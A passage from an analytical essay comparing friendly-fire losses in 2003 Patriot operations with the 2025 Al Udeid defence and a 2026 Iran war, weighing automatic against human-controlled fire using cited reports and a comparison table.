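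Much less is known about the controls around the Kuwaiti pilot than about the weapon. According to an article published in The Aviationist four days after the shootdown, it was unclear whether the aircraft shared a data link, which IFF modes they were using, how well Kuwait's defences were connected to the coalition's and whether the coalition's air operations centre had a full picture of who was flying. The former F/A-18 pilot suggested that a ground controller may also have directed the Kuwaiti pilot on to the wrong aircraft, though he found even that close to implausible.

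Defense Daily's *What Operation Epic Fury revealed about air and missile defense* blames coalition forces for fighting one battle with several unconnected pictures of the sky. This is commentary rather than a finding, and it is hard to reconcile with Cooper's praise for a combined regional defence network. If this criticism is right, the coalition repeated a problem investigators found in 2003, when some batteries were badly connected even to their own battalions.

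Official confirmation has been slow. Air Data News' *F-15 fighter jet crashed over Kuwait under unclear circumstances* reported that neither CENTCOM nor Kuwait's defence ministry had confirmed what fired the missiles. In late September, Valduga's *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (2026), a Brazilian aviation report, still found no full public explanation of why the Kuwaitis misidentified the jets. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026), updated on 5 October, lists the three losses as friendly fire without giving a weapon or a cause. The likeliest account, that a Kuwaiti pilot fired short-range missiles, therefore rests on anonymous officials, the wreckage and a video. No evidence made public by early December 2026 links the losses to Patriot or to automatic fire.

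American forces had another case within days of that date. *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after 'incorrect targeting'* (Slayton, 2026) quotes CENTCOM's preliminary finding that an F-16 pilot ejected on 4 December because of "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft". The pilot is in good condition, and it is not clear whether anything hit the jet.

### How much carries over to 2003

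The later wars tell us most about the attack that planners feared in 2003 and least about the one that came.

| | Iraq war, 2003 | Al Udeid, June 2025 | Iran war, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ballistic missiles stopped | 9 in 30 days, all by Patriot | 13 in one attack | More than 1,500 in about 40 days, by all systems and countries |
| Friendly aircraft nearby | About 41,000 sorties | Very few | Many |
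| Crewed aircraft lost to friendly fire | 2, both to Patriot | None | 3, reportedly to a Kuwaiti fighter; 1 more after targeting by a US aircraft |

The 2025 defence of Al Udeid is good evidence that Patriot crews can stop nearly all of a volley, which supports the planners who wanted automatic mode available in case Iraq fired one. It gives only weak support for leaving that mode on for a month in which Iraq fired missiles one at a time and there were thousands of friendly flights. The hardware also changed a great deal after 2003, so the 2025 success rates can't be applied to the earlier war.

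Port Shuaiba gives a little evidence about D, the average number of people killed by a missile that gets through. The strike there was the deadliest on American troops in the Iran war and killed six, one more than the strike on the 2nd Brigade's headquarters in 2003. If six was the worst, the average was well below it. In the earlier break-even calculation, a low D favours more human control, because each missile that a cautious crew fails to stop kills fewer people. But American commanders in 2026 had dispersed their forces across the region, often to new sites, to make them less vulnerable, according to the DoD Inspector General's *Operation Epic Fury* (2026). In March 2003 the troops were packed into tent camps and a few ports, so a higher D was reasonable then.

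Patriot appears to have been much safer for friendly aircraft in 2026. The Congressional Research Service's October list covers 81 American aircraft lost or damaged and attributes none of the cases to a Patriot. The list comes from open sources, and Air Force Times' *Congressional report tallies 42 US aircraft lost or damaged* (2026) notes that an earlier edition was compiled without access to classified damage assessments.

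The number of interceptions is a poor basis for comparing 2026 with 2003, because mistaken shots depend mainly on how many friendly aircraft fly past the batteries and only a little on how many enemy missiles arrive. In 2003 Patriot shot down nine missiles and two friendly aircraft. At that ratio, 1,200 interceptions would have brought down more than 260 friendly aircraft. Nobody can work out the rate of mistaken shots in 2026 without a count of flights near Patriot batteries. Better training and extra oversight may explain why the losses were lower than that ratio implies, but so may better data links or friendly aircraft keeping farther away. Rafferty gave no figures for operating modes either, so the record can't show whether automatic fire has become safer or crews used it less.

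Most friendly-fire cases of the 2020s involve weapons that people fired. Janes reported that CENTCOM admitted the cruiser USS Gettysburg had "mistakenly fired on and hit" an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea in December 2024. Both airmen survived. In a worse case in 1994, two American F-15 pilots looked at two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, mistook them for enemy aircraft and shot them down, killing 26 people. A pilot who can see his target has far better information than a Patriot crew watching symbols in a closed cabin, but he can still misidentify it.

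These cases give strong reason not to assume that a human decision would have saved both aircraft in 2003. But they can't show that people make more mistakes than computers, because the public hears about the wrong shots and almost never about the ones that somebody decided not to take. If any pilot held his fire over Kuwait in March 2026, the public probably doesn't know about it. Nor would it know that Alpha Battery's officers held theirs if their soldiers had not talked to Robert Riggs.
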